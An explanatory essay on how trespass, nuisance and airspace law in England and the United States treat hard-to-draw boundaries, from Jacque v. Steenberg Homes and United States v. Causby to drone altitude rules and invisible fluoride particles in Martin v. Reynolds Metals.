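# Trespass, nuisance and airspace law as ways of handling vague physical boundaries

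## What are trespass and nuisance, and which crossings fit neither easily?

Trespass and private nuisance are the main legal claims that people in England and the United States bring when something from outside disturbs their land. Both are torts, civil wrongs for which the injured person sues the wrongdoer. Trespass means entering another's land, or causing a thing to enter it, without permission. Private nuisance means a substantial and unreasonable interference with another's use and enjoyment of land, usually by noise, smell, smoke or vibration from a neighbouring plot. (Public nuisance, which concerns streets, rivers and other shared spaces, is separate.) Neither claim requires the land to be fenced. The textbook chapter *Intentional Invasion of Land* quotes William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who wrote that every man's land is "in the eye of the law inclosed".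 Courts have since had to decide what counts as crossing that legal boundary.

Judges, more than legislatures, made the rules of trespass and nuisance. In a common-law system, a court decides a dispute and gives its reasons, and later courts with similar facts follow those reasons or explain why their own facts differ. Each US state has its own rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, which set out the common law in numbered sections to make it easier to read. Courts may cite a Restatement but need not follow it. The Institute has been drafting its fourth Restatement of property in instalments, and its members approved the trespass sections in 2021 and the first nuisance sections in 2022.

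### Trespass

Schremmer (2025), in *Subsurface Trespass in the Restatement (Fourth) of Property*, quotes the Restatement's new definition of trespass, which makes a person liable for intentionally entering land in another's possession or causing another person or a tangible thing to enter it. Staying on the land also counts, as does failing to remove a thing that one has a duty to remove. The claim belongs to whoever possesses the land, so a tenant can bring it. The wrong is complete at the moment of entry, so a defendant who causes no harm is still liable, though any harm increases the damages owed.

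Lawyers class trespass as an intentional tort, but the only intention required is to be in a particular spot or to put something there. Under the draft text in the American Law Institute's *Trespass to Land*, someone who walks across a neighbour's field has trespassed even if they reasonably believed it was their own. Goldberg notes in *On Being a Nuisance* (2024) that a driver whose car slides off an icy road onto a lawn has not trespassed. A careless driver who did damage might face a negligence claim instead. A reasonable mistake about the boundary does affect the remedy for trespass. It usually rules out punishment, and it weighs against ordering a builder to tear down a wall put in the wrong place in good faith. In criminal trespass, by contrast, the prosecutor typically has to prove that the defendant knew they lacked permission or was reckless about it.

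A defendant can escape liability by showing one of a few privileges, usually consent. Another is necessity, which lets a person enter to escape serious danger, though the entrant must normally pay for any damage. Goldberg cites *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court made a shipowner pay for the damage its steamer did to a dock when the crew kept it tied up through a storm. The casebook chapter *Trespass and Nuisance* calls the privileges narrow and finds no general principle of reasonableness behind the law of intentional trespass; it is no defence that the crossing was useful and did no damage.

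### Private nuisance

In nuisance cases, judges consider nearly everything they leave out in trespass cases. The draft Restatement's test, as Goldberg quotes it, is whether an activity or condition "substantially and unreasonably interferes" with the use and enjoyment of land in another's possession, without amounting to a trespass. As in trespass, the possessor sues. Judges measure the interference against local conditions, so noise that is a nuisance in a quiet suburb may not be one in a dense city. Duration also matters. In Goldberg's example, one loud party that keeps a neighbour awake for a night is not a nuisance, but a weekly one probably is. Building work that shakes a house for an hour is not a nuisance, but vibration that cracks the foundation may be. A claim fails if the trouble is serious only because the claimant, or the claimant's property, is unusually sensitive.

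"Unreasonable" here describes the burden on the neighbour, not the defendant's carelessness, so a hobbyist who takes every sensible precaution with a basement workshop can still be liable if the vibration next door is bad enough. English judges put the test somewhat differently. In the UK Supreme Court's *Fearn & others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023), the majority asked whether an ordinary person would find the interference substantial, and whether the defendant was doing more than making a common and ordinary use of its own land. On that view, the public benefit of the defendant's activity cannot defeat the claim, but it may affect the remedy, for example by justifying money instead of a ban.

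A nuisance can exist without anything crossing the boundary. In 1975 a New York trial judge held that a derelict building on West 93rd Street in Manhattan was a nuisance to the owner of a renovated apartment house almost directly opposite, and awarded $30,000 for the fall in that property's value. In the decision, which appears in Open Casebook's *Nuisance*, the judge said he had searched the New York reports and found no similar case. He also thought that the same dereliction might not be a nuisance in a neighbourhood already in decline. The case is probably near the limit of what counts as a nuisance. The defendant never appeared to argue, and the result is hard to reconcile with Goldberg's view that an activity is not a nuisance if its only ill effect is to lower the value of other people's land.

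### Damages, injunctions, easements and takings

A claimant who wins may get damages (money), an injunction, or both. Compensatory damages cover losses such as repair costs, inconvenience or a drop in value. Nominal damages, often a single dollar, recognize that a right was violated when the claimant has proved no loss. Punitive damages punish the defendant and deter others. An injunction is a court order to stop or undo something, such as an order to shut down a furnace or move a wall. Judges have some discretion over injunctions that they lack over compensation. Goldberg explains that in nuisance cases they must compensate proven losses, but ordinarily refuse an injunction where money would be an adequate remedy or the order would impose undue hardship on the defendant.

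Some crossings are lawful because the person crossing holds an easement, a right to use another's land for a limited purpose, such as walking across it or flying over it. Owners usually grant easements by agreement, but a person can also gain one by prescription, meaning long, open use that the owner neither permitted nor stopped. A taking is a government's appropriation of private property, for which the US Constitution requires just compensation. A government can take an easement as well as a whole plot. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that the government had taken an easement over a farm by flying military aircraft low above it.

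### Jacque v. Steenberg Homes

A 1997 Wisconsin case is the standard illustration of how strict trespass law can be. Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired farming couple, owned about 170 acres in the town of Schleswig. A neighbour had bought a mobile home from a dealer, Steenberg Homes, with delivery included in the price. The proper route was a private road, but it was under as much as seven feet of snow and had a curve so sharp that the crew would have needed rollers to get the home round it. Crossing the Jacques' field was easier, so Steenberg asked several times for permission, and the Jacques refused every time. They had reason to be wary, because in the 1980s they had lost land worth more than $10,000 to other neighbours through adverse possession, a doctrine that can give ownership of land to someone who has occupied it for long enough.

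On the morning of delivery, 15 February 1994, Harvey Jacque found the mobile home parked by the road and learned that the crew planned to cross the field anyway. The Jacques called in neighbours and the town chairman, and showed Steenberg's assistant manager an aerial map and a plat book to prove where their land was. The manager asked how much money it would take. Jacque replied that it was not a question of money and that the road was there to be used. One employee testified that the manager then told the crew to get the home in any way they could, but the manager denied it. The crew cut a path through the snow with a small loader and hauled the home across. The sheriff's department gave the manager a $30 citation.

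At trial, Steenberg conceded the trespass. The jury awarded $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, but the trial judge struck out the punitive award. *Barnard v. Cohen*, a 1917 Wisconsin libel case, allowed punitive damages only on top of compensatory damages, and the jury had found no loss to compensate. The court of appeals reluctantly agreed with the judge, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court restored the full $100,000.

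Justice William Bablitch's opinion in *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc*, published by FindLaw, begins with the reasoning behind the 1917 rule, that society has little interest in deterring conduct that causes no real harm. The court answered that the harm in deliberate trespass is the loss of the right to exclude, which happens at every entry whether or not anyone can put a price on it. The opinion cites an English case from 1814 that describes a man who walks up and down in front of a gentleman's dining-room window, then offers a halfpenny as the full value of the harm. The Jacques' right to refuse would have had no practical meaning if Steenberg could override it for a dollar. Repeated trespasses might also ripen into a legal right, and landowners who cannot rely on the courts may take matters into their own hands. A business that delivers mobile homes will also face the same choice again,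 and if each crossing costs only $30, it will save money by using the field instead of the road.

The court left *Barnard* in place but made an exception for intentional trespass to land, which is how common-law rules usually change. Steenberg objected that it had relied on the old rule, and asked the court to apply the exception only to future cases. The court refused, partly because the Jacques would then have paid to challenge the rule and gained nothing. It conceded that a ratio of 100,000 to 1 was "breathtaking", and that the award could not have stood if $1 had measured the actual harm. The company's defiance mattered a good deal to the size of the award. A crew that had honestly misread the map would also have committed trespass, but a court would have had little reason to punish it.

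### The puzzle of small crossings

A mobile home is an easy case because everyone could see it cross a line that was on the map. Most crossings are not like that. A household lamp emits about ten billion billion photons a second, and some of them pass through the window and land on the house opposite. Sound waves and gas molecules also cross between properties, aircraft pass overhead, and groundwater moves underneath. People don't ask permission for these crossings, and it is hard to see how they could.

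Philosophers face the same difficulty with self-ownership, the view that people own their bodies much as they own property. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) gives the example of a driver whose exhaust leaves a few particles in a neighbour's lungs. If the neighbour is entitled to refuse the particles, the driver is not allowed to drive. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, makes the same point about very mild pollution and the risk from planes overhead, and concludes that powerful rights against every infringement threaten everyone else's liberty. A literal rule against crossing land boundaries would similarly let householders forbid any neighbour's lamp whose light reached their land.

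If only harmful crossings counted as wrongs, Steenberg would have done nothing wrong and the Jacques would have recovered nothing, because the jury found no loss beyond the nominal dollar. Owners could claim compensation for losses but could not refuse a crossing, which would leave little of the boundary.

One compromise is to ignore trivial crossings and forbid the rest, but it is hard to decide where to draw the line. In an example from the economist David Friedman, which Econlib (2014) repeats, firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's house violates the neighbour's property rights, and turning on a lamp presumably does not. Both acts send photons over the same boundary, and nothing in the physics marks the point at which permission becomes necessary. The Mises Institute reports an objection of principle from a 2019 article by Mulkeen: if the value of an activity can outweigh a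 minor crossing, rights begin to give way to social utility, which is what their defenders wanted to prevent. That seems right about case-by-case weighing. It has less force against a flat cut-off that ignores the activity's value, though somebody still has to choose the cut-off.

Three different things can be unclear about a crossing, and it helps to keep them apart:

- **Where the line runs.** On the surface a survey usually settles this. Open Casebook observes that the measurements in a deed tell people what is a trespass, usually without any need for a judge. Deeds are much less help with height and depth.
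- **What counts as crossing it.** A truck plainly counts, but no survey can establish whether drifting smoke or a beam of light does. Courts commonly treat noise, odour and light as matters for nuisance, though the American Bar Association notes that some jurisdictions allow trespass claims for intangible intrusions.
- **How much crossing is too much.** The weekly party is a problem of this kind. Everyone may agree on the property line and on the fact that sound passes over it, and still disagree about how much of it a neighbour has to bear.

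A New Jersey dispute of the 1950s, also in Open Casebook, began as a trespass case and became a nuisance case. Ralph and Mitzi Sans lived beside a golf course, and from six in the morning until twilight players walked along a narrow strip between their lawn and a lake to reach the third tees. The couple first sued for trespass, but dropped that claim when it emerged that the strip was not theirs. That settled where the boundary ran, but golfers who stayed on their own side of it could still make the house unpleasant to live in, so the case became about how much disturbance a family had to put up with. The trial court ordered the club to stop using the tees, and an appeals court upheld the order.

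Designers of AI systems that should stay out of people's homes, bodies and property unless invited now face the same puzzle.

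## How far up does a landowner's property go?

Lawyers long answered this question with a Latin maxim, *cuius est solum, eius est usque ad coelum et ad inferos*, which means that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it to the sky and below it to the depths. Nobody is sure who coined it. *Airspace Ownership Controversies in the United States* (Simoneau, 2023) gives three accounts. One credits Cino da Pistoia, an Italian jurist of the early fourteenth century. Another puts the maxim in the Justinian Code "around 1200 AD", which cannot be right, because Justinian died in 565. The third and most likely source is Accursius, a thirteenth-century scholar whose *Glossa Ordinaria* was the standard set of notes on Roman law, though the idea may already have been old when he wrote it down. Edward Coke brought the maxim into English law in his *Institutes* in the early seventeenth century, and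 Blackstone repeated it in the eighteenth.

For Blackstone, the practical point was that nobody may put up a building that overhangs another person's land. Claeys points out in *On the Use and Abuse of Overflight Column Doctrine* that a few pages earlier Blackstone had listed light, air and water among the things that remain in common and belong to people only while they use them. Some later judges accepted both ideas. In *Galbraith v. Oliver* (1867), a Pennsylvania dispute between residents and a coal-burning flour mill, the judge cited the maxim as the theory but said that in practice a man could insist only on as much air as his health, comfort and the safety of his property required.

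### Eaves, arms and a telephone wire

Before aircraft, lawsuits over the space above someone's land nearly always concerned something close to the ground. In 1930, a federal judge in Ohio reviewed the older trespass cases and found the maxim in suits about nesting birds, overhanging roofs and branches, gunshot, telephone wires, and a horse that had kicked through a fence and hit someone.

Courts ruled less uniformly than the maxim suggests. In *Pickering v. Rudd* (1815), the English judge Lord Ellenborough doubted that a board projecting over a garden was a trespass, because a balloonist would then be liable to the occupier of every field he flew over. In *Murphy v. Bolger* (1888), as summarized by LexPlug, a barn roof stuck out sixteen feet above the neighbour's soil, and Vermont's Supreme Court allowed the neighbour to bring ejectment, an action to recover possession of land. In 1902 the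 Iowa Supreme Court held that reaching an arm across the boundary was a trespass. The New York Court of Appeals noted in 1906 that earlier New York judges had ruled both ways on eaves, cornices and leaning walls.

The New York court was deciding *Butler v. Frontier Telephone Co*. On about 1 January 1903, eleven months before the Wright brothers first flew, a telephone company strung a wire across a lot in Buffalo without the owner's consent. It took the wire down on 10 January, soon after the owner sued. The New York Appellate Division (1905) observed that practically the only money still at stake was the legal costs, but its judges wanted the principle settled.

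The owner won. The Court of Appeals reasoned that if a wire was harmless because it touched no soil, so was a thick cable, and so was a beam resting on posts next door. The same would be true of a bridge, or even a house built on the bridge, since it too would occupy only air. This is a good argument against letting a neighbour build over someone's garden. But the court tied its ruling to occupation that was "physical, exclusive and permanent", which describes a wire or a roof but not something that briefly passes overhead.

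### Five theories and four lawsuits

Once planes began to fly, a literal reading of the maxim made every flight a series of trespasses. One New Jersey judge put a large sign on his roof warning pilots not to fly over. By 1944, 23 states had enacted provisions from a model statute drafted in 1921. These gave the space above land to the owner of the surface but allowed planes to fly through it, unless they flew dangerously or low enough to interfere with the existing use of the land.

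In that year the lawyer Charles Rhyne sorted the courts' views of what a landowner has into five theories, which Simoneau lists:

- all the air above the land, without limit;
- all the air above the land, subject to a public right to fly through it;
- the air up to a height set by statute, with any lower flight a trespass;
- the air as far up as the owner could effectively possess it, with no owner for the rest;
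- only the air the owner actually occupies, with no complaint about other flights unless they do damage.

The Massachusetts Supreme Court relied on a statutory height of 500 feet in *Smith v. New England Aircraft Co.* (1930). The Smiths lived beside an airport and objected only to flights between 100 and 1,000 feet. The court held that flights above 500 feet were lawful and lower ones were trespasses, but it refused to ban the low flights because the Smiths had not proved actual damage. Rhyne thought the reasoning was confused. Legislatures had chosen 500 feet as a safety rule for pilots, and he saw no reason why it should also mark the upper limit of anyone's property. A federal judge in Ohio used the same height in the dispute between the Swetlands, who owned 135 acres, and a company building an airport across the road.

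In *Thrasher v. City of Atlanta* (1934), Georgia's Supreme Court used possession rather than altitude to decide how far up a landowner's property goes. It described a pilot as a mere transient who was in "free territory" as long as the plane stayed above anything the occupier could reasonably possess.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went furthest in *Hinman v. Pacific Air Transport* (1936). The Hinmans had sued two airlines whose planes often flew below 100 feet. The court held that landowners have only as much of the space above them as they use, for only as long as they use it, and "All that lies beyond belongs to the world." It upheld the dismissal of both suits because the Hinmans were not using the air. The rule has some appeal, since the boundary rises when the owner builds and falls when the building comes down. But it leaves the owner of an empty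 field with almost no grounds for complaint, however low the planes fly. It is also hard to reconcile with *Butler*, where the wire ran through air that the owner had left empty.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the Hinmans' case, and the lower courts went on disagreeing for another ten years.

### United States v. Causby

Thomas Lee Causby and his wife bought 2.8 acres outside Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1934, and later kept about 400 chickens there. The plot was a strip 100 feet wide and 1,200 feet long, near a quiet airfield. In May 1942 the armed forces began flying bombers, transports and fighters from the airfield. The farm lay directly under the approach to one runway, whose end was 2,275 feet from the house. The approved glide path fell one foot for every 30 feet forward and crossed the farm at 83 feet, which was 67 feet above the house, 63 above the barn and 18 above the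 tallest tree.

Pilots used this runway for only about 4% of take-offs and 7% of landings, depending on the wind, but when they did, many planes came over close together. Some passed low enough to blow old leaves off the trees, and at night their lights lit up the farm. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as six to ten in a day and about 150 in all. The Causbys gave up their chicken business, slept badly and worried that a plane would hit the house.

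The Causbys could have sued a private airline for trespass or nuisance. Because the defendant was the United States, they instead claimed that it had taken their property without just compensation, and asked for $7,035. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, awarded $2,000 in 1945. The sum was small, but the government appealed because hundreds of other air bases had neighbours who could make similar claims.

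The government's lawyers argued that Congress had created a public right to fly through "navigable airspace", the air above the minimum safe altitudes set by the Civil Aeronautics Authority, then the aviation regulator. They said the pilots were exercising that right because the authority had approved this glide path. They also argued that nobody owns air they have not built in, and that noise from authorized flights was at most a side effect, for which the Constitution requires no payment.

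In *United States v. Causby* (1946), Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the maxim in a few lines. He wrote that it "has no place in the modern world" because otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits. Claeys disputes the popular story that Douglas saved aviation from a rigid rule. He thinks the better judges had always treated the maxim as a way to protect valuable uses of land, and had already adapted it sensibly. The four lawsuits of the 1930s mostly support him, since the courts all left high flights alone and disagreed only about low ones.

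Douglas then turned to low flights. The government's lawyers had conceded at oral argument that if the planes had made the farm uninhabitable, that would have been a taking. Douglas saw no difference in kind between destroying all of the land's use and destroying part of it. He reasoned that an elevated railway built over the farm at 83 feet would plainly take something, even with no supports resting on the soil, and that planes regularly flying the same line did much the same. He distinguished an earlier case, in which people living beside a railway had recovered nothing for ordinary noise and smoke, because the planes flew directly over the farm.

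The government also could not rely on the approved glide path. The minimum safe altitude was 500 feet by day and 1,000 at night for airlines, and between 300 and 1,000 feet for other aircraft. Approving a glide path that passed through 83 feet did not set 83 feet as a safe altitude for flight in general, so the planes had been flying below the public's airspace.

In the Causbys' case, Douglas wrote that a landowner must have "exclusive control of the immediate reaches of the enveloping atmosphere", or nobody could put up a building or plant a tree. The owner has at least as much of the space above the land as they can occupy or use, even if they have not built in it. This keeps part of *Hinman* but drops its harshest feature. Flights amount to a taking only when they are "so low and so frequent" that they interfere directly and immediately with the owner's use of the land. The Court said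 it did not need to decide where the immediate reaches stop.

These two statements suggest different tests. Exclusive control sounds like trespass, where one entry is enough for liability, while interference with use sounds like nuisance, where a court asks how serious the interference was. The Causbys satisfied both tests, so Douglas never had to choose between them, and lawyers have argued ever since about which one applies.

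Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by Justice Harold Burton. Private planes had crossed the farm since 1934, and the majority did not seem to think that merely passing through the column of air was a taking. Black argued that the remaining complaints, noise and glare, were ordinary torts, since nobody would say that loud cars take possession of the houses along a highway. He could not believe that the Constitution divided the air into compartments "by imaginary metes and bounds" to match the plots below. He thought Congress had meant minimum altitudes to cover landing and take-off too, and he quoted a House report according to which they would come down to ground level at airports. He worried more that courts lacked the staff and techniques to manage a fast-changing industry, and that a constitutional ruling would be harder to adjust than a statute.

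### From a vague standard to 365 feet

In 1946 the Court agreed that the government had taken an easement over the Causbys' land, but it sent the case back without the Causbys being paid that year, because the findings did not describe the easement. They omitted the frequency of the flights, the permitted altitude, the type of plane and whether the easement was permanent.

In *Causby v. United States* (1948), the Court of Claims described the government's easement as a right to fly over the Causbys' farm between 83 and 365 feet. The lower limit was the height of the glide path, because the government claimed no right to fly beneath it. The upper limit was 300 feet, the lowest altitude at which the regulator let any type of aircraft fly over any terrain, plus the height of the tallest thing on the property, a 65-foot tree.

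Judge Whitaker recognized that a free right to fly at 366 feet would stop the Causbys from putting up a building as tall as the Empire State Building. But he saw only the remotest chance of anyone building so high on a chicken farm, and said that flights above 365 feet did not interfere with any use the family might conceivably make of the land. Where a tall building was a real possibility, he wrote, the problem would be different and the government would have to pay for the airspace. By then the government had abandoned the easement. The Causbys received $1,435, which included the value of the dead chickens, plus interest at 4% a year from 1 June 1942 until payment. At simple interest, that added about $320 by the date of judgment. The total was less than the original $2,000, probably because the easement had turned out to be temporary.

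The court got 365 feet from the vague standard by finding the lowest height the pilots claimed, the lowest height open to the public and the tallest thing on the land, then checking the result against what the owner could realistically do there. On a plot where the tallest tree was 40 feet, the same method gives 340 feet. In a city centre the result might fail the check, and the court would have to start again. Nobody could have worked out 365 feet from the Supreme Court's opinion, and the figure bound only these parties. It also priced a right that the government had already used, and the court did not hold that the Causbys could sue any pilot who passed at 364 feet.

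Rhyne's complaint about safety rules applies here too. The regulator chose 300 feet to keep aircraft from hitting things, and a heavy bomber at 366 feet is about as loud as one at 364. The court found that higher flights did not disturb the use of this farm, which is a better basis than adopting the regulator's number without question, but it explained little about how it knew. Reaching this answer took more than five years and three rulings.

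### Who pays for the approach to an airport?

In 1958 Congress adopted something close to Black's reading and redefined navigable airspace to include the air that planes need for take-off and landing. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962) that this change did not end claims like the Causbys'. The county owned the Greater Pittsburgh Airport, whose approved approach path left 11.36 feet between the lowest planned line of flight and the chimney of Griggs's house. Witnesses compared the noise to that of a riveting machine or a steam hammer.

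Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had ruled that the county had not taken Griggs's property, if anyone had, because it flew no planes. Douglas, again writing for the majority, disagreed. The county had chosen the site and the runway but had not acquired enough property. It needed the air at the end of the runway as much as the ground under the runway, just as a county that builds a bridge needs land for the approach roads. Black dissented again because he thought the federal government, having taken control of the airspace, should pay. After *Griggs*, an airport's owner could owe a householder compensation even if the planes flew lawfully.

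### Photographs and cranes in England

England had dealt with most overflight by statute. In 1920 Parliament barred trespass claims over planes flying at a reasonable height, in a provision that TIME's *People* quotes as beginning "No action shall lie in respect of trespass." A 1949 Act repeated the protection. The statutes did not settle what rights a landowner had to the airspace at common law.

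In *Bernstein v. Skyviews* (1978), Skyviews photographed country houses from the air and tried to sell the pictures to their owners. Lord Bernstein sued for trespass after the company offered him a picture of his house in Kent. The judge, Sir Hugh Griffiths, found that the plane had probably crossed Bernstein's land, but held that this was not trespass. A landowner's rights extend only as high as the ordinary use and enjoyment of the land and its buildings requires. Above that height, the owner has no more right than anyone else. Taken literally, the maxim that a landowner owns everything up to the heavens would make a satellite a trespasser every time it passed over a suburban garden. Bernstein's claim concerned a single flight, and Griffiths added that constant surveillance from the air, with every activity photographed, might well be a nuisance.

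English judges are much stricter about anything fixed to the ground. In *Kelsen v. Imperial Tobacco* (1957), the court ordered the company to take down an advertising sign that stuck out a few inches over a neighbouring shop. In *Woollerton & Wilson v. Richard Costain* (1970), the arm of a builder's crane swung about 50 feet above a roof in Leicester. It did no damage, but the builders admitted the trespass. The judge granted an injunction but suspended it until the builders expected to finish the job, so the crane could keep swinging over the roof until then. Later judges have declined to follow the decision.

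In *Anchor Brewhouse v. Berkley House* (1987), developers in London argued that *Bernstein* had changed the rule for cranes as well. The judge, Sir Richard Scott, disagreed. He reasoned that balancing the owner's interests against the public's made sense for aircraft, which have to cross other people's land, but that a structure on neighbouring land that invades the owner's air is a trespass at any height, even if the owner has no use for the space. He granted the injunction and did not suspend it. *Butler* had reached much the same conclusion eighty years earlier.

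### Drones and the proposed 200-foot line

Drones are hard to place under either line of authority because they pass over land like planes but can fly at the height of a crane or hover outside a bedroom window. Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, small drones may generally fly anywhere from the ground up to 400 feet, while most crewed aircraft must stay at least 500 feet up, or 1,000 feet over towns. Drones therefore fly mostly in the airspace where *Causby* left the owner's rights undefined.

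The older tort rule gives householders only modest help. Under the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, which combines both parts of *Causby*, a flight is a trespass only if it enters the immediate reaches of the airspace and substantially interferes with the use of the land. The Uniform Law Commission, a national body that drafts model laws for the states, sought a clearer rule for drones. Its first draft would have made it a trespass to fly a drone below 200 feet over someone's land without permission, whether or not the landowner could prove any disturbance.

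The FAA and others objected to the 200-foot line, and in 2019 the drafting committee replaced it with a test of substantial interference. A court would weigh a list of circumstances, including the drone's altitude and how often it flew over. The new draft also dropped the concept of "immediate reaches". Property-rights advocates then campaigned against the draft. One wanted a zone that owners could close to all drones, and a way to identify the operator. Another proposed either restoring the 200-foot line or presuming interference whenever a drone flew below the top of the tallest structure on the plot. The Commission withdrew the draft shortly before its members were due to vote.

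Both sides relied on *Causby*. The owners' side quoted its passages on exclusive control and its statement that invasions of low airspace are "in the same category as invasions of the surface". They also argued that air below 500 feet is not navigable airspace, so the public has no right to fly there. The drone industry's lawyers replied that Douglas tied the owner's control to the enjoyment of the land, and that the government had to pay because the flights ruined a farm rather than because they crossed a boundary. In their view, navigable airspace is wherever the FAA lets a given kind of aircraft fly. They argued that letting each owner close the air would put millions of amateurs in charge of air traffic, and that a drone on a short trip would need the consent of everyone below.

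The industry has the better reading of what *Causby* decided. But the Court was considering when flights amount to a *taking*, and a trespass can be far too small for that, so the case does not establish that a single pass at 30 feet is lawful. The substantial interference test also gives a householder little protection against a quiet drone that is used once to look in. A fixed altitude line would cover that flight, but few people standing in a garden can tell 190 feet from 210. Most drones must now broadcast their position and altitude, which makes a line easier to enforce than it was when the Commission first proposed one.

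Without a model law, states have adopted different rules. Nevada lets an owner sue over a drone flight below 250 feet only if the operator has flown that low over the property before and the owner has told them not to. Businesses with FAA approval are exempt as long as they do not unreasonably interfere with the existing use of the land. California's legislature passed a 350-foot trespass line in 2015, but the governor vetoed it. The state then made it an invasion of privacy to enter the airspace over someone's land to record their private activities. Newton, a city in Massachusetts, banned drone flights below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission. A federal judge struck down the ban in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017) because the FAA's ceiling was also 400 feet, which left drones almost nowhere to fly. The ruling concerned a city ordinance, so it does not settle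 how far a state's trespass law can go, but it suggests that a state setting a high line could face a similar challenge.

The FAA is meanwhile preparing for far more drone traffic. Its proposed Part 108 rule would let operators routinely fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without the individual waivers that many now need. The agency published the proposal on 7 August 2025, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Congress gave it 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final version. On 3 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July. Much of the argument has been about collisions. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones.

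*States Sue FAA Over Drone Delivery Review* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to offer drone delivery in nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026, and that Wing has asked to serve as many as 75 sites around Houston. In July 2026 the FAA finished a nationwide environmental assessment to support approvals of such services and found no significant impact. On 28 September, 15 states, including New York and California, and Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, challenged the finding in the federal appeals court in New York. They argue that the agency did not properly analyse the safety risks and other environmental effects. *US states challenge FAA environmental review of commercial drone package rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the assessment modelled the noise of an average of 1,150 deliveries from one hub, with drones flying below 400 feet and avoiding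 parks, campgrounds and other noise-sensitive places.

The states are not claiming trespass, and a win would probably require the FAA to do more analysis without giving any householder a right to the air. A family living beside a busy hub would have to bring its own case. *Causby* also involved low, frequent flights, and someone chose the hub's location, as someone chose the airport's in *Griggs*. But the owners in both cases sued a government under the Constitution. Against a private delivery company, the family would ordinarily have to rely on its state's law of trespass or nuisance.

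## When do smoke, dust, noise, vibration and light count as entering land?

The overflight cases were about how high an owner's land extended, since everyone agreed that an aircraft was a solid object. With smoke and noise, neighbours usually know where the boundary is but disagree about whether anything has entered. Trespass law traditionally required a direct entry by a person or a tangible thing. Shot from a neighbour's gun met this test, but smoke usually failed, either because judges did not regard it as tangible or because the wind had carried it over, making the entry indirect.

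The directness requirement came from the old forms of action, the fixed categories into which a claimant had to fit a complaint. According to *A Trend Toward Coalescence of Trespass and Nuisance*, a law review note, a claimant suing over a direct entry did not have to prove harm, and could win even if the intruder had meant to help. For an indirect entry, the claimant had to prove actual damage and that the defendant had acted intentionally or carelessly. Lawyers later simplified the test by calling an entry a trespass if the invading thing was visible to the naked eye and a nuisance otherwise. The Alabama Supreme Court's *Borland v. Sanders Lead Co., Inc.* (1979) describes this "dimensional" test as a fiction that spared judges from deciding whether the entry had been direct and substantial.

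The shortcut was easy to use, but it made a property right depend on whether people could see what had entered the land. By the middle of the twentieth century, any educated person knew that an invisible gas consists of matter, as a brick does, and that sound is a movement of air molecules. Judges then had to explain why sending a brick onto someone's land was trespass but sending an invisible gas onto it was not.

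### Floodlights at a drive-in cinema

On 31 August 1946 a drive-in cinema opened just north of Portland, Oregon, next to a new horse-racing track. The track held its first races fifteen days later, under about 350 floodlights of 1,500 watts each. The track's owners had aimed the lights at the track, and the nearest cluster was 832 feet from the cinema's screen, but enough light spilled over to spoil the picture, and the cinema had to refund its customers at least once. The stray light at the screen was about as bright as the light of a full moon, and the cinema had already built a box around the screen to block moonlight. The track's owners fitted 100 hoods and later 30 louvres to the lights, which helped but did not solve the problem.

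The cinema sued in both trespass and nuisance, and lost. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Amphitheaters, Inc. v. Portland Meadows* (1948), Justice Brand thought the trespass claim led to an absurd result. Any unauthorized entry was a trespass in Oregon, even without damage, so if light could enter land, anyone who cast light on a neighbour's plot would be liable. The cinema's lawyers cited *Causby* and other cases about low flights. Brand answered that those cases grew out of the old maxim about owning the air, and that he did not need to argue the difference between a cannonball and a ray of light.

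The nuisance claim failed because showing films outdoors is abnormally sensitive to light. Brand relied partly on a 1902 decision about a telegraph company. Electric trams in Cape Town had induced currents in the company's lines and disrupted its signals. The company lost because landowners cannot increase their neighbours' liabilities by putting their own property to a special use.

Brand's argument about trespass proves less than he thought. It shows only that light cannot enter land if every entry is wrongful without proof of harm. He kept that rule and denied that light could enter. Eleven years later his court instead accepted that light could enter and gave up the rule.

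### Martin v. Reynolds Metals

The Martins raised cattle near Reynolds Metals' aluminium plant in Troutdale, Oregon. Making aluminium by electrolysis gives off fluoride compounds, as gases and as particles too small to see. In November 1950 Reynolds installed a system to collect the fumes, but about 800 pounds of fluorides still escaped every day between August 1951 and January 1956. Some settled on the Martins' grass and water and poisoned their cattle. The Martins sued for $450,000 in compensation and $30,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge refused punitive damages but awarded $71,500 for the lost use of the land and $20,000 for its deterioration, since brush and weeds had spread where cattle no longer grazed.

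Reynolds argued on appeal that this was at most a nuisance. The label mattered because Oregon gave owners six years to sue for trespass but only two for other injuries to land. For a nuisance, the Martins could recover only for the two years before they sued. If the harm was spread evenly over the period, that would have cost them more than half of the $91,500.

In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (1959), Justice O'Connell reasoned that each particle was a physical thing, and that nobody would have doubted its entry was a trespass if it had been bigger. Reynolds wanted trespass to exclude anything that failed what O'Connell called "the dimensional test, whatever that is". But courts had already found trespasses by airgun pellets, drops of molten lead, soot from a mill, and spray from a cooling tower on a theatre roof, and O'Connell saw no size below which the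 entry of an object should stop counting as trespass.

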